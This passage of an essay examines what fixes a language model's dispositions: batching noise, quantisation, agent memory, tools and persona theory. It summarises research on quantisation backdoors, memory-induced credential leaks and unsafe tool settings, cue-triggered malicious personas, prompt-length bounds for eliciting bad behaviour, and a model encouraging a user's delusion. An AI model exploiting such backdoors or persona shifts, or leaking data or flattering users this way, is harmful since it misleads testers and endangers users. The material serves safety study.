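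The experiment refutes premise 1 if "way of running" covers only the temperature and the decoding rule, but the premise survives, with one more variable in r, if the phrase also covers the batch. The engineers gave a reason to add the batch when they removed its influence and saw the differences disappear. Without such a test, defenders could save the premise from any result by inventing a new variable. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) reports a similar check on 55 cases, some of them refusals and others ordinary test questions, in which the score of a small model's answer had changed with the batch. Of these changes, 22 occurred again with the standard kernels of vLLM, a widely used program for running models, and none occurred again with batch-invariant kernels.

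A real counterexample to premise 1 would need two runs with all the same settings, including the batch, but different output distributions. Some GPU operations could produce one, because their cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish, and the order can change how the total is rounded. A defender of the premise can treat the cores' timing as another source of chance, like the random draw in sampling, and define the output distribution as an average over it. Identical systems in identical conditions have the same average even if their individual runs differ.

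### How far the distribution moves

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) directly measured changes in token probabilities, since comparing text generated at temperature 0 does not show how large those changes are. They ran four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters on Nvidia and Huawei GPUs and varied the other prompts in the batch. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those near 0 or 1 shifted much less, and the pattern was similar for all four models. Batching thus changes the output distribution as well as the choice of token.

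The softmax formula explains much of this pattern. At temperature 1, raising a token's score by a small amount δ raises its probability p by about p(1 − p)δ. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when p is 0.5 and 0.09 when p is 0.1, but only about 0.001 when p is 0.999.

Greedy decoding makes these small shifts look large. Suppose the two leading tokens have scores of 2.500 and 2.499, and all others are far behind. At temperature 1, their probabilities are about 50.02% and 49.98%, and a rounding error of 0.002 in the second score hardly changes them. At temperature 0, the same error can move all the probability from the first token to the second. The answers about Feynman probably split at such a near tie. Both answers are true, because Queens is part of New York City, so the difference in text doesn't show a difference in honesty or accuracy.

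Refusals are a more worrying case. Kadadekar scored 31,410 answers from three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters under different batch conditions, and an automatic scorer found changes in 0.51% of the safety tests. One person then reviewed 63 candidate changes by hand and found that only 17 were real changes in behaviour. The corrected rate of about 0.16% is therefore rough, but a refusal rate averaged over many prompts could move by no more than the share of answers that change. In a larger set of 15 models, that share ranged from zero to 2.39%, with 159 changes from compliance to refusal and 81 in the other direction.

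Other tasks seem more sensitive. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) cites work by Atil and colleagues in which accuracy on the same questions varied by double-digit percentages between runs at temperature 0. Length may explain part of the gap, because a refusal is usually clear from the first few words, whereas an early difference in a long answer can change everything after it. Fu and colleagues also expect models that give shorter answers to be less affected. If r leaves out the batch, premise 1 therefore holds approximately for average refusal rates but poorly for particular long answers.

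### Temperature, hardware and rounded weights

Temperature does not undermine premise 1, because r already includes it. The same is true of top-k sampling, another common setting, which discards all but the k most probable tokens. With k = 3, the toy customer-service network could not deny the refund request at any temperature.

Setting the temperature to 0 does not remove the other variables in r. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that Qwen 2.5 7B, at temperature 0, gave the same text for every seed on only 17.6% of prompts, probably because of batching. *Stochastic CHAOS* lists the GPU model, the driver and the software library as other things that can change the arithmetic. An exact version of premise 1 has to hold all of these constant.

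Rounding the weights is different because it changes θ. Operators often save memory by quantising a model, which means storing each weight in fewer bits, such as 8 or 4 instead of 16. Suppose a model's final activations are (1.0, 0.5), the row of weights for refusing is (0.62, 0.31) and the row for complying is (0.58, 0.37). Refusing gets a score of 0.775 and complying gets 0.765, so under greedy decoding the model refuses. After rounding to one decimal place, the rows are (0.6, 0.3) and (0.6, 0.4), the scores are 0.75 and 0.80, and the model complies.

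The two models have different parameters, even if the operator sells both under one name, so this is not a counterexample to premise 1. It is, however, a reason not to treat a model's name as standing for a single set of dispositions. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), the same open-weight models have performed differently at different providers, which is consistent with differences in quantisation (θ), serving software (r) and the template that lays out a conversation as tokens (x).

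Kadadekar cites Hong and colleagues, who showed that compression can change a model's safety behaviour in ways that ordinary tasks don't reveal, and Egashira and colleagues, who showed that attackers can exploit quantisation. The attack is possible because many different weights round to the same value. An attacker can start with a model that is harmful after rounding, then retrain it to behave well at full precision while keeping every weight within the range that rounds to the harmful version. The published file then passes tests, but a user who quantises it gets the harmful model. Each version's own parameters fix its dispositions, and a test of one version is weak evidence about the other.

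### Agents with memory, tools and filters

Premise 2 works well for a model that answers from a single context. But many deployed systems are agents, which combine a model with software that saves notes between tasks, carries out commands and checks the results. *DriftGuard* (2026) describes lasting memory as a standard component of commercial agents.

Let u be a user's request and m the notes that the memory software retrieves for it. The model's output distribution is then p(y | u, m; θ, a, r). As notes accumulate, m changes, and the answer to the same u can change while θ, a and r stay the same. This is no objection to premise 2 if "contexts" means everything the model receives, because the notes are part of x. But people who use an agent usually want to know how it responds to *requests*, and two agents with identical models can respond differently to the same request. If "contexts" means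 requests, premise 2 is false of the agent's dispositions unless it also requires the two systems to share memory, tools and filters.

Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering More, Risking More*, measured how much an agent's memory can make its answers unsafe without any attacker. They saved a copy of the memory after every 200 tasks and tested each copy on the same 40 requests, without letting the agent store anything new. They also ran the same model on each request with no memory. They counted an unsafe answer as memory-induced only if the answer without memory was safe and the unsafe content came from the retrieved notes. Counting mistakes over time would not have isolated the effect of memory. When they ran an email assistant on a real mailbox from the energy company Enron in the period before its collapse, unsafe answers accumulated faster over time even for an agent without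 memory, because the emails became more sensitive.

In simulations of a medical practice and a university registrar's office, the share of memory-induced violations generally rose as notes accumulated. It reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that search widely through old notes, but often stayed between 10% and 20% for a design that keeps only recent ones. These figures greatly overstate the rate in ordinary use because they come from requests that had caused trouble in a pilot run. Randomly chosen requests showed the same upward trend at lower rates.

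Notes that are harmless separately can combine to cause a violation. In one case, an assistant had processed two authorised emails about severance pay, one offering £15,000 to an employee and the other offering £25,000 to a colleague. Its memory software summarised them as a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000, which nobody had approved.

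Al-Tawaha and colleagues also tested agents that work on a programmer's computer, using two platforms, OpenClaw and SecLaw. They filled the agents' memory with up to 20,000 tokens of routine, unrelated notes and gave them 20 tasks involving files that contained passwords and other credentials. In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed credentials more often as the memory grew. With the longest memory, GPT-5.4 exposed them in 10% of cases on OpenClaw and 30% on SecLaw. Twenty tasks are too few for a precise comparison, but the increase fits the distinction between a model's dispositions and those of the system around it.

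Memories that have nothing to do with a task can still affect how an agent carries it out. Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, gave eight models memories of a user's personal habits and then a professional task that required calling a software tool. In one scenario, the user likes to skim novels, and the agent has to choose between a quick and a comprehensive check before merging a large product catalogue. With these memories, the models moved 38% to 83% of the critical settings towards a worse value, compared with 5% to 12% with neutral memories. The scenarios were a deliberate worst case, which another model had repeatedly rewritten to maximise the effect. Some of the effect came from words that the memories shared with the tool's settings. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios to remove this overlap, 85% of the effect remained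 for Gemini 3.1 Pro but only 41% for GPT-5.4.

The same researchers found that in Llama-3.3-70B, the irrelevant memories pushed activations in the same direction as an explicit instruction to adopt the habit at work. Retrieved notes therefore seem to act like prompts, by changing x. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) uses the term "goal drift" for an agent's gradual departure from its original instructions through biases in its memory. *A Survey on Autonomy-Induced Security Risks in Large Model-Based Agents* (2025) describes "value drift" as a shift in the agent's internal representation of values. If an agent's parameters are frozen, these terms can describe the agent but not the model. Erasing the notes removes their influence, but would not undo a change to the parameters.

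Tools matter too, because a tendency to choose lax settings has no effect unless a tool offers them. Dabas and colleagues scanned 6,062 publicly listed tools and flagged 608 as having vulnerable settings. They then tested random samples with GPT-5.2 and produced the effect for 42 of 50 flagged tools but only 3 of 50 others. One flagged tool manages code projects on GitLab. When the model had memories of a user's relaxed attitude to risk, it made a private project public and exposed code subject to health-privacy law.

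Filters can act before the model as well as after it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that examines the retrieved notes and predicts whether they will lead to a violation, so that software can remove them before the model answers. In the two simulated offices, it caught 97% and 98% of the violations, but it also raised many false alarms. An agent with this monitor would be safer than one without it, even if both used the same model. For the same reason, testing an agent with an empty memory only shows how it behaves before it has accumulated notes.

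### Two shops with the same opening hours

Even with the same memory, tools and filters, two systems can differ in traits that depend on the world outside them. Suppose two bakeries use identical copies of a model, run in the same way, with identical instructions stating that the shop closes at six. The first bakery closes at six, but the second now closes at four and nobody has updated its instructions. When a customer asks about closing time, both copies answer "six". Only the first bakery's copy is correct, so the copies differ in accuracy even though their parameters, contexts and words are the same.

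The two copies need not differ in honesty. Each states what it represents as true on the basis of its instructions, and the second has no information to the contrary. Now suppose the second bakery's owner adds a note explaining that the shop closes at four but asking the assistant to say six so that latecomers order online. If the assistant complies, its answer is dishonest, while the first copy's answer is still honest. But the first copy would have given the same dishonest answer if it had received the same note, so the two copies still have the same disposition to be honest.

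Premise 2 is false of accuracy because calculating accuracy requires knowing the state of the world as well as the output distribution. As with other extrinsic dispositions, the premise does hold for a closely related disposition, in this case the disposition to repeat the opening hours in the instructions. If a bakery gave its assistant a tool for looking up the current hours, the system would keep giving true answers when the hours changed, even though its parameters stayed the same.

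### Whether safety is a property of a model

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a similar point about harm in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that, with a few exceptions, nobody can answer questions about safety by considering a model alone. Their main example is phishing, in which a fraudster sends an email that persuades the recipient to open a harmful link or attachment. The email may only mention an urgent deadline and ask the recipient to click, so a marketing department could ask for the same one. The page behind the link makes the email malicious, and the fraudster has no reason to show the model that page.

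This argument is consistent with premise 1 and depends on something like it. If the fraudster and the marketer send the same context, the model has the same output distribution for both, so it cannot refuse one more often than the other. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 identical requests come from fraudsters. A model that helps with probability h will help 10h fraudsters and 990h honest users on average, and any change to its parameters that halves the first number also halves the second. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that the main defences against misuse have to be outside the model, such as email scanners and lists of dangerous websites.

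They extend the argument to biological weapons, where most of what a would-be attacker needs to ask is about ordinary biology, and to disinformation. Research on vaccine hesitancy found that true but misleading social media posts had about fifty times the effect of false ones. A propagandist could therefore ask a perfectly truthful model for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading framing afterwards.

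Engineers in older industries have long judged safety in context. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, point out that the same humanoid robot poses different risks in a care home, where it may touch frail people, and in a factory, where it mainly endangers maintenance staff. A standard for cars does allow engineers to assess a component separately from its eventual use. McDermid and colleagues have found this difficult even for an electric motor, because engineers have to consider every arrangement of motors and wheels that might include it, and a general-purpose language model has far more possible uses than a motor.

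Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents, bias and some other failures. They also accept that some outputs, such as sexual abuse images of children, are harmful however they are used. They originally listed intimate images made without the subject's consent as another exception, but withdrew it because a model can't determine whether the subject has consented. Many developers instead make their models refuse to generate any nude images. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that a worthwhile trade-off, but they don't think the same of refusing to write any emails.

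Cullen O'Keefe replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (2024) that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model, and sometimes on the system or its deployment. The example of nude images supports him, because changing the model is a sensible precaution even though the relevant fact, consent, lies outside it. But his claim about where to intervene is separate from the determination claim, which is about what identical copies must share. Changing the parameters can make harm less likely even if the parameters alone don't determine how much harm occurs. Narayanan and Kapoor don't consider work on models useless, so they disagree with O'Keefe less than the two titles suggest.

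Their argument is also weaker for honesty than for misuse, because it applies when the context lacks the fact that makes an answer harmful. When a model lies to its user about whether it has finished a task, its context usually includes a record of what it did. Training can therefore teach it to respond differently depending on whether it finished, which is impossible with the fraudster and the marketer.

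### "Propensities" in the European Union's code

European regulation similarly distinguishes a model's tendencies from its surroundings. Independent experts drafted the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, published on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the code as a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and lists Anthropic, Google and OpenAI among the signatories.

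In the *Code of Practice* (2025), model propensities "encompass inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Examples include misalignment with human intent, a tendency to use capabilities to manipulate or deceive, discriminatory bias, "lawlessness" and collusion with other AI systems. Capabilities are a separate category of risk source, as are affordances and other factors such as access to tools, the level of human oversight and the number of users. The definition is close to the ordinary idea of a disposition, but it does not specify the circumstances in which the behaviour occurs or what fixes a propensity.

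A "model" in the code is also not simply a set of parameters, because the glossary allows for many versions of one model, which may differ in fine-tuning, tools or safety measures. Two versions can therefore have identical parameters but different propensities if one has a tool or filter that the other lacks. The testing rules reflect this by requiring signatories to match the expected conditions of use, including tools and supporting software. Chan (2026), in *Requirements for Model Specifications in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, notes that signatories must also describe how they intend the model to behave and supply its system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of its context.

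Some of the listed propensities also depend on the world, as accuracy does. The code describes lawlessness as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that a person in a similar position would have, and those duties vary from place to place. An assistant that records phone calls without telling the other party may act lawfully in one country while an identical copy breaks the law in another.

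## How one set of parameters can behave like many characters

A change of context alone can make a model behave very differently, even when the law, its tools and its parameters stay the same. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) put harmful questions to Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. When the context contained only the question, 0.5% to 4.5% of the answers were harmful, depending on the model. When it also told the model to be a character who would probably comply, 65.3% to 88.5% were. This is consistent with the determination claim, which only requires identical systems to agree when they receive the same context. But it raises the question of how much of a model's behaviour the context can determine, and whether a trait such as harmfulness then belongs to the model or to the character it plays.

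### Prompts as programs

In theory, the context can determine almost everything about how a model behaves. In *Ask, and It Shall Be Given*, Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) prove that a single finite transformer can compute any computable function if it is given the right prompt. A function is computable if some step-by-step procedure gives the correct output for every input. The same prompt must work for all of a function's inputs, and there may be infinitely many, so the prompt can't simply list the answers.

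Qiu and colleagues construct the transformer by hand. Its prompts are programs for a simple imaginary computer with two endless tapes of 0s and 1s. An instruction can move along a tape, write a digit, jump to another instruction depending on the current digit, or halt. This program, for example, flips a digit:

1. If the digit is 1, go to instruction 4.
2. Write 1.
3. Halt.
4. Write 0.
5. Halt.

Swapping the digits in instructions 2 and 4 gives a program that leaves the digit as it was. The transformer can run both programs with the same parameters. It writes a record of each step and uses the record to work out what the tapes now contain. Without these intermediate steps, a transformer can't compute whether a string of arbitrary length contains an odd number of 1s. Olah's comparison of parameters to a compiled program still fits this network, but the program is an interpreter, which only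 runs other programs.

The right prompts could make this transformer behave like an assistant that always repeats its notes or like one that always contradicts them, because both follow computable rules. Its parameters determine its response to every prompt but don't give it a character of its own.

The proof shows that such a transformer exists, but not that any trained model is one. It assumes exact arithmetic, greedy decoding, room for a record of any length, and a simplified form of attention that looks only at the best-matching positions. Real models round their numbers and have a maximum context length, and training sets their parameters for other purposes. At the opposite extreme, a network whose parameters are all zero gives every token the same score whatever the prompt. Trained models lie between these extremes, and only experiments can show where.

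### How a prompt shifts the odds

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, ask what a prompt can do to a behaviour that training has made rare but not impossible. They write the model's distribution over text, before any prompt, as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight of the ill-behaved component is α. Text in the context changes the weights according to Bayes' rule, so the component that made this text more probable gains weight. Suppose that α is 0.001, which means odds of 1 to 999, and that each sentence in the context is ten times as probable under P₋ as under P₊. Every sentence then multiplies the odds by ten:

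| Sentences in the context | Odds of P₋ to P₊ | Weight of P₋ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 10 to 999 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 100 to 999 | 9.1% |
| 3 | 1,000 to 999 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 10,000 to 999 | 90.9% |
| 5 | 100,000 to 999 | 99.0% |

If the network's distribution is a mixture of this kind, its conditional probabilities will match the table whether or not the network carries out this calculation.

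Wolf and colleagues score behaviour from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and assume that the average score of P₋ is at most some negative number γ after every prompt. Their main theorem gives a prompt length, in sentences, at which some prompt brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε:

length = [ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4] / β

Here β is a lower bound on how strongly, on average, each further sentence typical of P₋ favours P₋. In the example, β is ln 10, or about 2.3. With ε = 0.01, the formula gives 5.6 sentences. If training had reduced α to one in a million, the formula would give 8.6, so making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer lengthens the prompt by only three sentences.

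A prompt can bring out every behaviour with a non-zero probability only under the theorem's assumptions. For example, if a model ignores its context and makes each sentence rude with a probability of 1%, no prompt can make it ruder. The theorem doesn't apply to this model because its distribution contains no persistently rude component. With such a component, the probability of an unbroken run of rude sentences would stay at α or above however long the run, but in this model it shrinks towards zero as the run gets longer. The theorem is therefore about models whose bad behaviour comes from something like a character rather than from isolated slips.

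Under further assumptions, Wolf and colleagues show that common safeguards lengthen the prompt needed to make the model misbehave but don't rule out such a prompt. A fixed instruction to behave well means the user must add text proportional to the instruction's length. In a conversation, the model's well-behaved replies in the context count as evidence for P₊, so the user has to supply more text. Generating n answers and keeping the best one adds ln(n)/β sentences to the prompt, or three sentences for a thousand answers in the example.

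Nobody can extract the components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues used a substitute. They fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable, sampled text from the copy, and placed that text in the original model's context. The original came to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the length they had estimated from the two models' distributions. A standard aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. For a model with only pretraining, β was about five times smaller. They conjecture that post-training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt.

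### Characters learned from text

The idea that the components are characters is older than this theorem. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, trace it to a writer known as janus, who in 2022 described language models as simulators that can produce a vast range of characters to suit the context. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) developed it in *Role Play with Large Language Models* with an analogy to the game of twenty questions. A human player picks an object and answers questions about it, but a language model commits to no object and only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, so each answer narrows the set of possible objects. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that a model similarly keeps a set of possible characters open, and the conversation narrows it.

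*R²A* (2026) puts the idea into a formula that separates choosing a character from playing it. For a finite set of characters z, it becomes

p(y | x; θ, a, r) = Σ_z q(z | x) × P(y | x, z)

where q is the probability that context x brings out character z, and P is the probability that this character would produce y. The same parameters fix both q and P, and the network doesn't need separate parts for them. Suppose a model can play an assistant who lies 1% of the time and a pushy salesman who lies 60% of the time. If ordinary contexts bring out the salesman with a probability of 2%, the model lies in 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.60 = 2.2% of them. If a story set in a car showroom raises that probability to 70%, the rate is 42.3%, although neither character has become any less honest.

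Marks and colleagues apply this picture to commercial assistants in their persona selection model. In pretraining, a network learns to simulate many personas, because predicting what a person will write next requires some model of that person. Post-training then refines one persona, the Assistant. Users mainly interact with this character, so its traits should explain most of what the system does.

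Some of the evidence is behaviour that nobody would deliberately train for. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 explains why humans crave sugar, it refers to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". A Claude model running a vending-machine business told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues also gave Claude Opus 4 the beginning of a sentence in which it was about to mention a secret goal, and the model wrote that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and post-training is very unlikely to have rewarded an interest in them. The network seems to have drawn on text about AI systems in its training data.

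Other evidence that one model can behave like many characters comes from how models generalise. Researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although its training had included no examples of it doing so. Emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behaviour that can follow training on insecure code, is also consistent with this, because someone who secretly inserts flaws into code is likely to be malicious in other ways.

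Measurements of activations suggest that post-training mostly reuses representations learned in pretraining. In one comparison, fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) finds that simple classifiers detect emotional content in base models as accurately as in their post-trained versions. Marks and colleagues warn that this evidence may be one-sided, because researchers may find features inherited from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones.

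Some behaviour doesn't look like that of any character. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned that it was true, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and said it was true. Marks and colleagues think the network was portraying a knowledgeable assistant badly, like an actor given contradictory stage directions. They may be right, but if every odd answer can count as a bad performance, few answers could count against the theory. Its predictions about generalisation are a better test, because researchers can make them before training the model.

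### Agency outside the Assistant

Marks and colleagues leave open whether the Assistant's traits explain everything a model does. On the "masked shoggoth" view, named after a monster from horror fiction, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. Someone who knew the character well could then still be wrong about how the model would act in an unusual situation. On the "operating system" view, the network is a neutral simulator with no goals. Only the characters it simulates have agency, which roughly means having preferences about the future and acting to satisfy them. Post-training might still add something like a content filter.

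An intermediate possibility is that post-training creates a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play Alice, who knows the results and lies about knowing them. Or it might play Alice most of the time but switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Bob tells the truth when he says he doesn't know, so no character lies. The system still withholds information that its parameters contain, and someone who studied only the honesty of its characters would miss this.

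An experiment by Marks and colleagues bears on the choice between the views. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user was about to flip a coin. Heads would mean a probability exercise, one of the model's preferred tasks, and tails would mean writing a program to help poison a city's water. The message broke off just before the result, and the model continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, even though it was writing the user's words and not the Assistant's. The preference persisted across many variants, whereas the base model usually gave the two results about equal chances.

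This is evidence against the idea that a post-trained model purely predicts text, since the outcome of a fair coin flip doesn't depend on the task. But it doesn't show that the network is a shoggoth with preferences of its own. The Assistant's traits might instead carry over into other voices, or the network might have learned to predict stories that turn out as the Assistant would like. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given only a request for a poem about cats, without the usual conversation format, it continued the text as if it were part of a computer file, much as a base model would. This is evidence against a shoggoth, since a network with strong goals of its own could have used the opportunity to pursue them.

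All of these views are compatible with the determination claim. If there is a shoggoth, its goals are in the parameters too, and every copy of the model has them. The views differ on whether the traits of the Assistant are a good summary of what the parameters do.

### Personas in more capable systems

Personas may explain later models less well than they explain present ones. Neural networks have learned to play chess and Go at superhuman level by trial and error, without any human examples, so this kind of training can produce goal-directed behaviour that doesn't come from characters in text. Marks and colleagues expect that much more post-training will give language models more chances to learn such behaviour, especially in settings unlike anything in human writing, such as controlling hundreds of factories at once. They add that post-training grew substantially in 2025 without making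 the persona selection model noticeably less useful to them, though this is an impression rather than a measurement.

The essay *I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* accepts the theory as roughly true but argues that it will fail for superintelligent systems, which are far more capable than people. The training text contains no real examples of a kind superintelligence, so a network would have to extrapolate from the Assistant it knows. That extrapolation would be shaped by training on mathematics and programming problems, which is unlike how people develop their values. The essay also points out that some of what makes reasoning models effective, such as generating several answers and picking the best, involves no character. A character can still influence which answers are generated and which one is chosen.

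One reply to the essay is that people who made themselves superintelligent would have no example to follow either, so the comparison with human growth favours humans less than it seems to. Another is that training changes a model gradually, and motivations strengthened along the way will probably persist. Even if they do persist, they may not be good, since a character that only pretends to be kind could persist too. The essay is also mainly about whether a persona's values will remain good, and a persona whose values had worsened might still explain the model's behaviour.

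### Changing the character from inside

Shanahan and colleagues did not claim that characters have explicit representations inside the network, but later experiments found activation patterns that correspond to character traits and showed that changing these patterns changes the model's behaviour. Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025. As Beckmann and Butlin describe the method, researchers prompt a model to show a trait, such as sycophancy, and then to suppress it. The persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations in the two cases. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure can run automatically given only a description of the trait. Chen and colleagues obtained seven vectors, including ones for evil, sycophancy and a tendency to make up facts, in two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

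To steer the model, researchers add a multiple of the vector to its activations as it runs. Suppose the activations average (0.9, 0.2) when a model flatters and (0.1, 0.6) when it doesn't, so the vector is (0.8, −0.4). Suppose also that in some context the activations are (1.0, 0.5). If the row of weights is (0.5, 2.0) for an honest opinion and (1.0, 0) for flattery, the scores are 1.5 and 1.0, which at temperature 1 gives the honest opinion a probability of 62%. Adding half the vector changes the activations to (1.4, 0.3) and the scores to 1.3 and 1.4, which lowers the probability of the honest opinion to 48% without changing any weights.

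Steering is consistent with the claim that parameters fix a network's dispositions, because the steered and unsteered models run differently. Beckmann and Butlin note that fine-tuning can have exactly the same effect by teaching an adapter to add a constant vector at every step.

Lu and colleagues mapped characters on a larger scale. They chose 275 roles, from analyst to ghost, and wrote five instructions for each. Each of their three models answered 240 questions under every instruction, giving 1,200 answers per role. Another model removed answers that didn't express the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers. They used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most. Between 4 and 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among roles, although each model has thousands of activations at every position.

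The most important direction was nearly the same in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. Bards, ghosts and hermits were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants at the other. The default Assistant was close to the consultants' end, but nearer the middle on the other leading directions. Lu and colleagues defined the Assistant Axis as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average over the fully played roles. When they steered Qwen away from the Assistant and told it to be an economist, one of its answers gave São Paulo as its birthplace. Without steering, its answer to the same question named the company that developed it.

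The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Steering base models along it made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants and less often in religious terms, which supports the persona selection model. But the directions that separate roles account for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations during ordinary conversations. Much of the rest probably reflects topic and wording, so the axis is far from a complete description of the model's state.

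Models also moved along the axis in conversations where nobody asked them to play a role. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects. The tested models stayed close to the Assistant when helping with programming or writing, but drifted away from it in therapy-like conversations and discussions of AI consciousness. In one case, a simulated user became convinced that they had discovered a new kind of mind. Qwen hedged at first, but later encouraged the belief, even after the user mentioned that relatives were worried.

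The content of a user's latest message predicted the model's position on the axis fairly well (R² of 0.53 to 0.77) but hardly predicted how far the model had moved since its last answer (R² of 0.10). Lu and colleagues conclude that the position depends mostly on the latest message. The table of odds above gives every sentence equal weight, whereas these models seem to give recent text more. This comparison is inexact because each message also depended on the conversation before it.

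To keep models near the Assistant, Lu and colleagues used a method called activation capping:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the axis (scaled to length 1), ⟨h, v⟩ is the position of h along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 5 and the position is 2, the formula adds 3v to bring the position up to 5. If the position is 7, nothing changes. Capping Qwen and Llama this way reduced harmful answers to the role-playing prompts by nearly 60% without lowering their scores on four tests of general ability. The capped model also gave more cautious answers when given the same messages from the conversation about the new kind of mind.

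Position on the axis is only a rough guide to harm. Models further from the Assistant were more likely to answer a harmful question on the next turn, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). Angel and demon personas were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demons were more harmful. Lu and colleagues tested only open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, with no extended reasoning. The simulated users in their study may also behave differently from real ones.

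Beckmann and Butlin investigated how a character persists from one answer to the next. A transformer stores intermediate results for every earlier position in its context, and later positions draw on them. The researchers gave Qwen 3 32B a conversation in which it had come to speak as a conscious being, and edited only the stored results for its own earlier answers, moving them towards the Assistant character. When they asked who it was, the unedited model called itself a "ghost in the machine" all ten times, and the edited model called itself a language model all ten times. The text of the conversation was the same in both cases, so the model had been continuing its character partly from a stored internal state, and not just inferring it afresh from the text.

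### Personas that wait for a cue

A persona can also stay hidden until something in the context triggers it. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained models to behave this way. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B on 500 examples of harmless requests preceded by a rare word or short phrase and given malicious answers, and on 500 examples of the same requests without this cue and with benign answers. Afterwards, the cue sharply increased the malicious trait in the models' answers, while without the cue the trait stayed near its original level.

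Like the model in the earlier example that lies only when its context contains a password, these models have the malicious disposition even when the cue is absent. Su and colleagues call the lasting disposition a "character" and its expression in a particular answer a "persona". They also found that models fine-tuned on malicious answers were more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt matched the malicious character's outlook. A theme or a tone may therefore trigger a persona, and either is harder to search for than a password.

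### Whose trait is it?

If one network can play both an honest assistant and a dishonest salesman, it isn't obvious which character a claim about its honesty describes. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) argues that, so far as a post-trained model has a "self", it is the Assistant. That is a sensible default for a product that mostly appears as the Assistant, but it leaves out how the model behaves as other characters. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) measured Gemma-3-27B's preferences over 500 tasks, once with no persona prompt and once with each of fifteen persona prompts, and treated the results as sixteen separate profiles.

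Beckmann and Butlin similarly ask whether a language model's mind, if it has anything like one, belongs to the model, to a single conversation, or to a persona. They follow the philosopher David Chalmers in doubting that it belongs to the model, because a model's behaviour varies too much between contexts to fit one set of beliefs and desires. A single conversation is more coherent, but its character can change partway through. Phineas Gage is a possible comparison. He was a railway worker whose personality changed after an iron rod went through his head, but he is still usually regarded as the same person. A new persona also has access to everything the network stored under the old one, just as Gage kept his memories. Beckmann and Butlin's argument for personas is that coherent values are found in them. They do not decide between the conversation view and two versions of the persona view.

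They also distinguish personas from shallower roles. In work they cite, a helpful assistant playing the villain Voldemort still refuses harmful requests, but a model in which researchers have induced a Voldemort persona more deeply does not. What a model says in a role can therefore be poor evidence about the persona underneath, and behaviour that continues after the role ends may be better evidence.

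We don't have to attribute a disposition to only the model or only the character. When we say "as the Assistant, this model rarely lies", we attribute a disposition to the model and treat the character as part of the circumstances. This statement and "as the salesman, this model often lies" can both be true. The parameters, the architecture and the way the model is run fix both facts, because they fix the whole mapping from contexts to output distributions. Similarly, x² is a fixed function, although it gives 4 when x is 2 and 9 when x is 3.

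Because a model's behaviour depends on context, calling it honest or harmful is incomplete without saying when. Some dispositions, such as how easily the model shifts from the Assistant to another character, belong to the model and not to any of its characters. In the example with the table, a model that starts with a weight of one in a thousand on the ill-behaved character reaches even odds after three sentences, and one that starts at one in a million takes six. Both would appear almost perfectly well behaved in tests of only the Assistant.

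## Whether different parameters can produce the same behaviour

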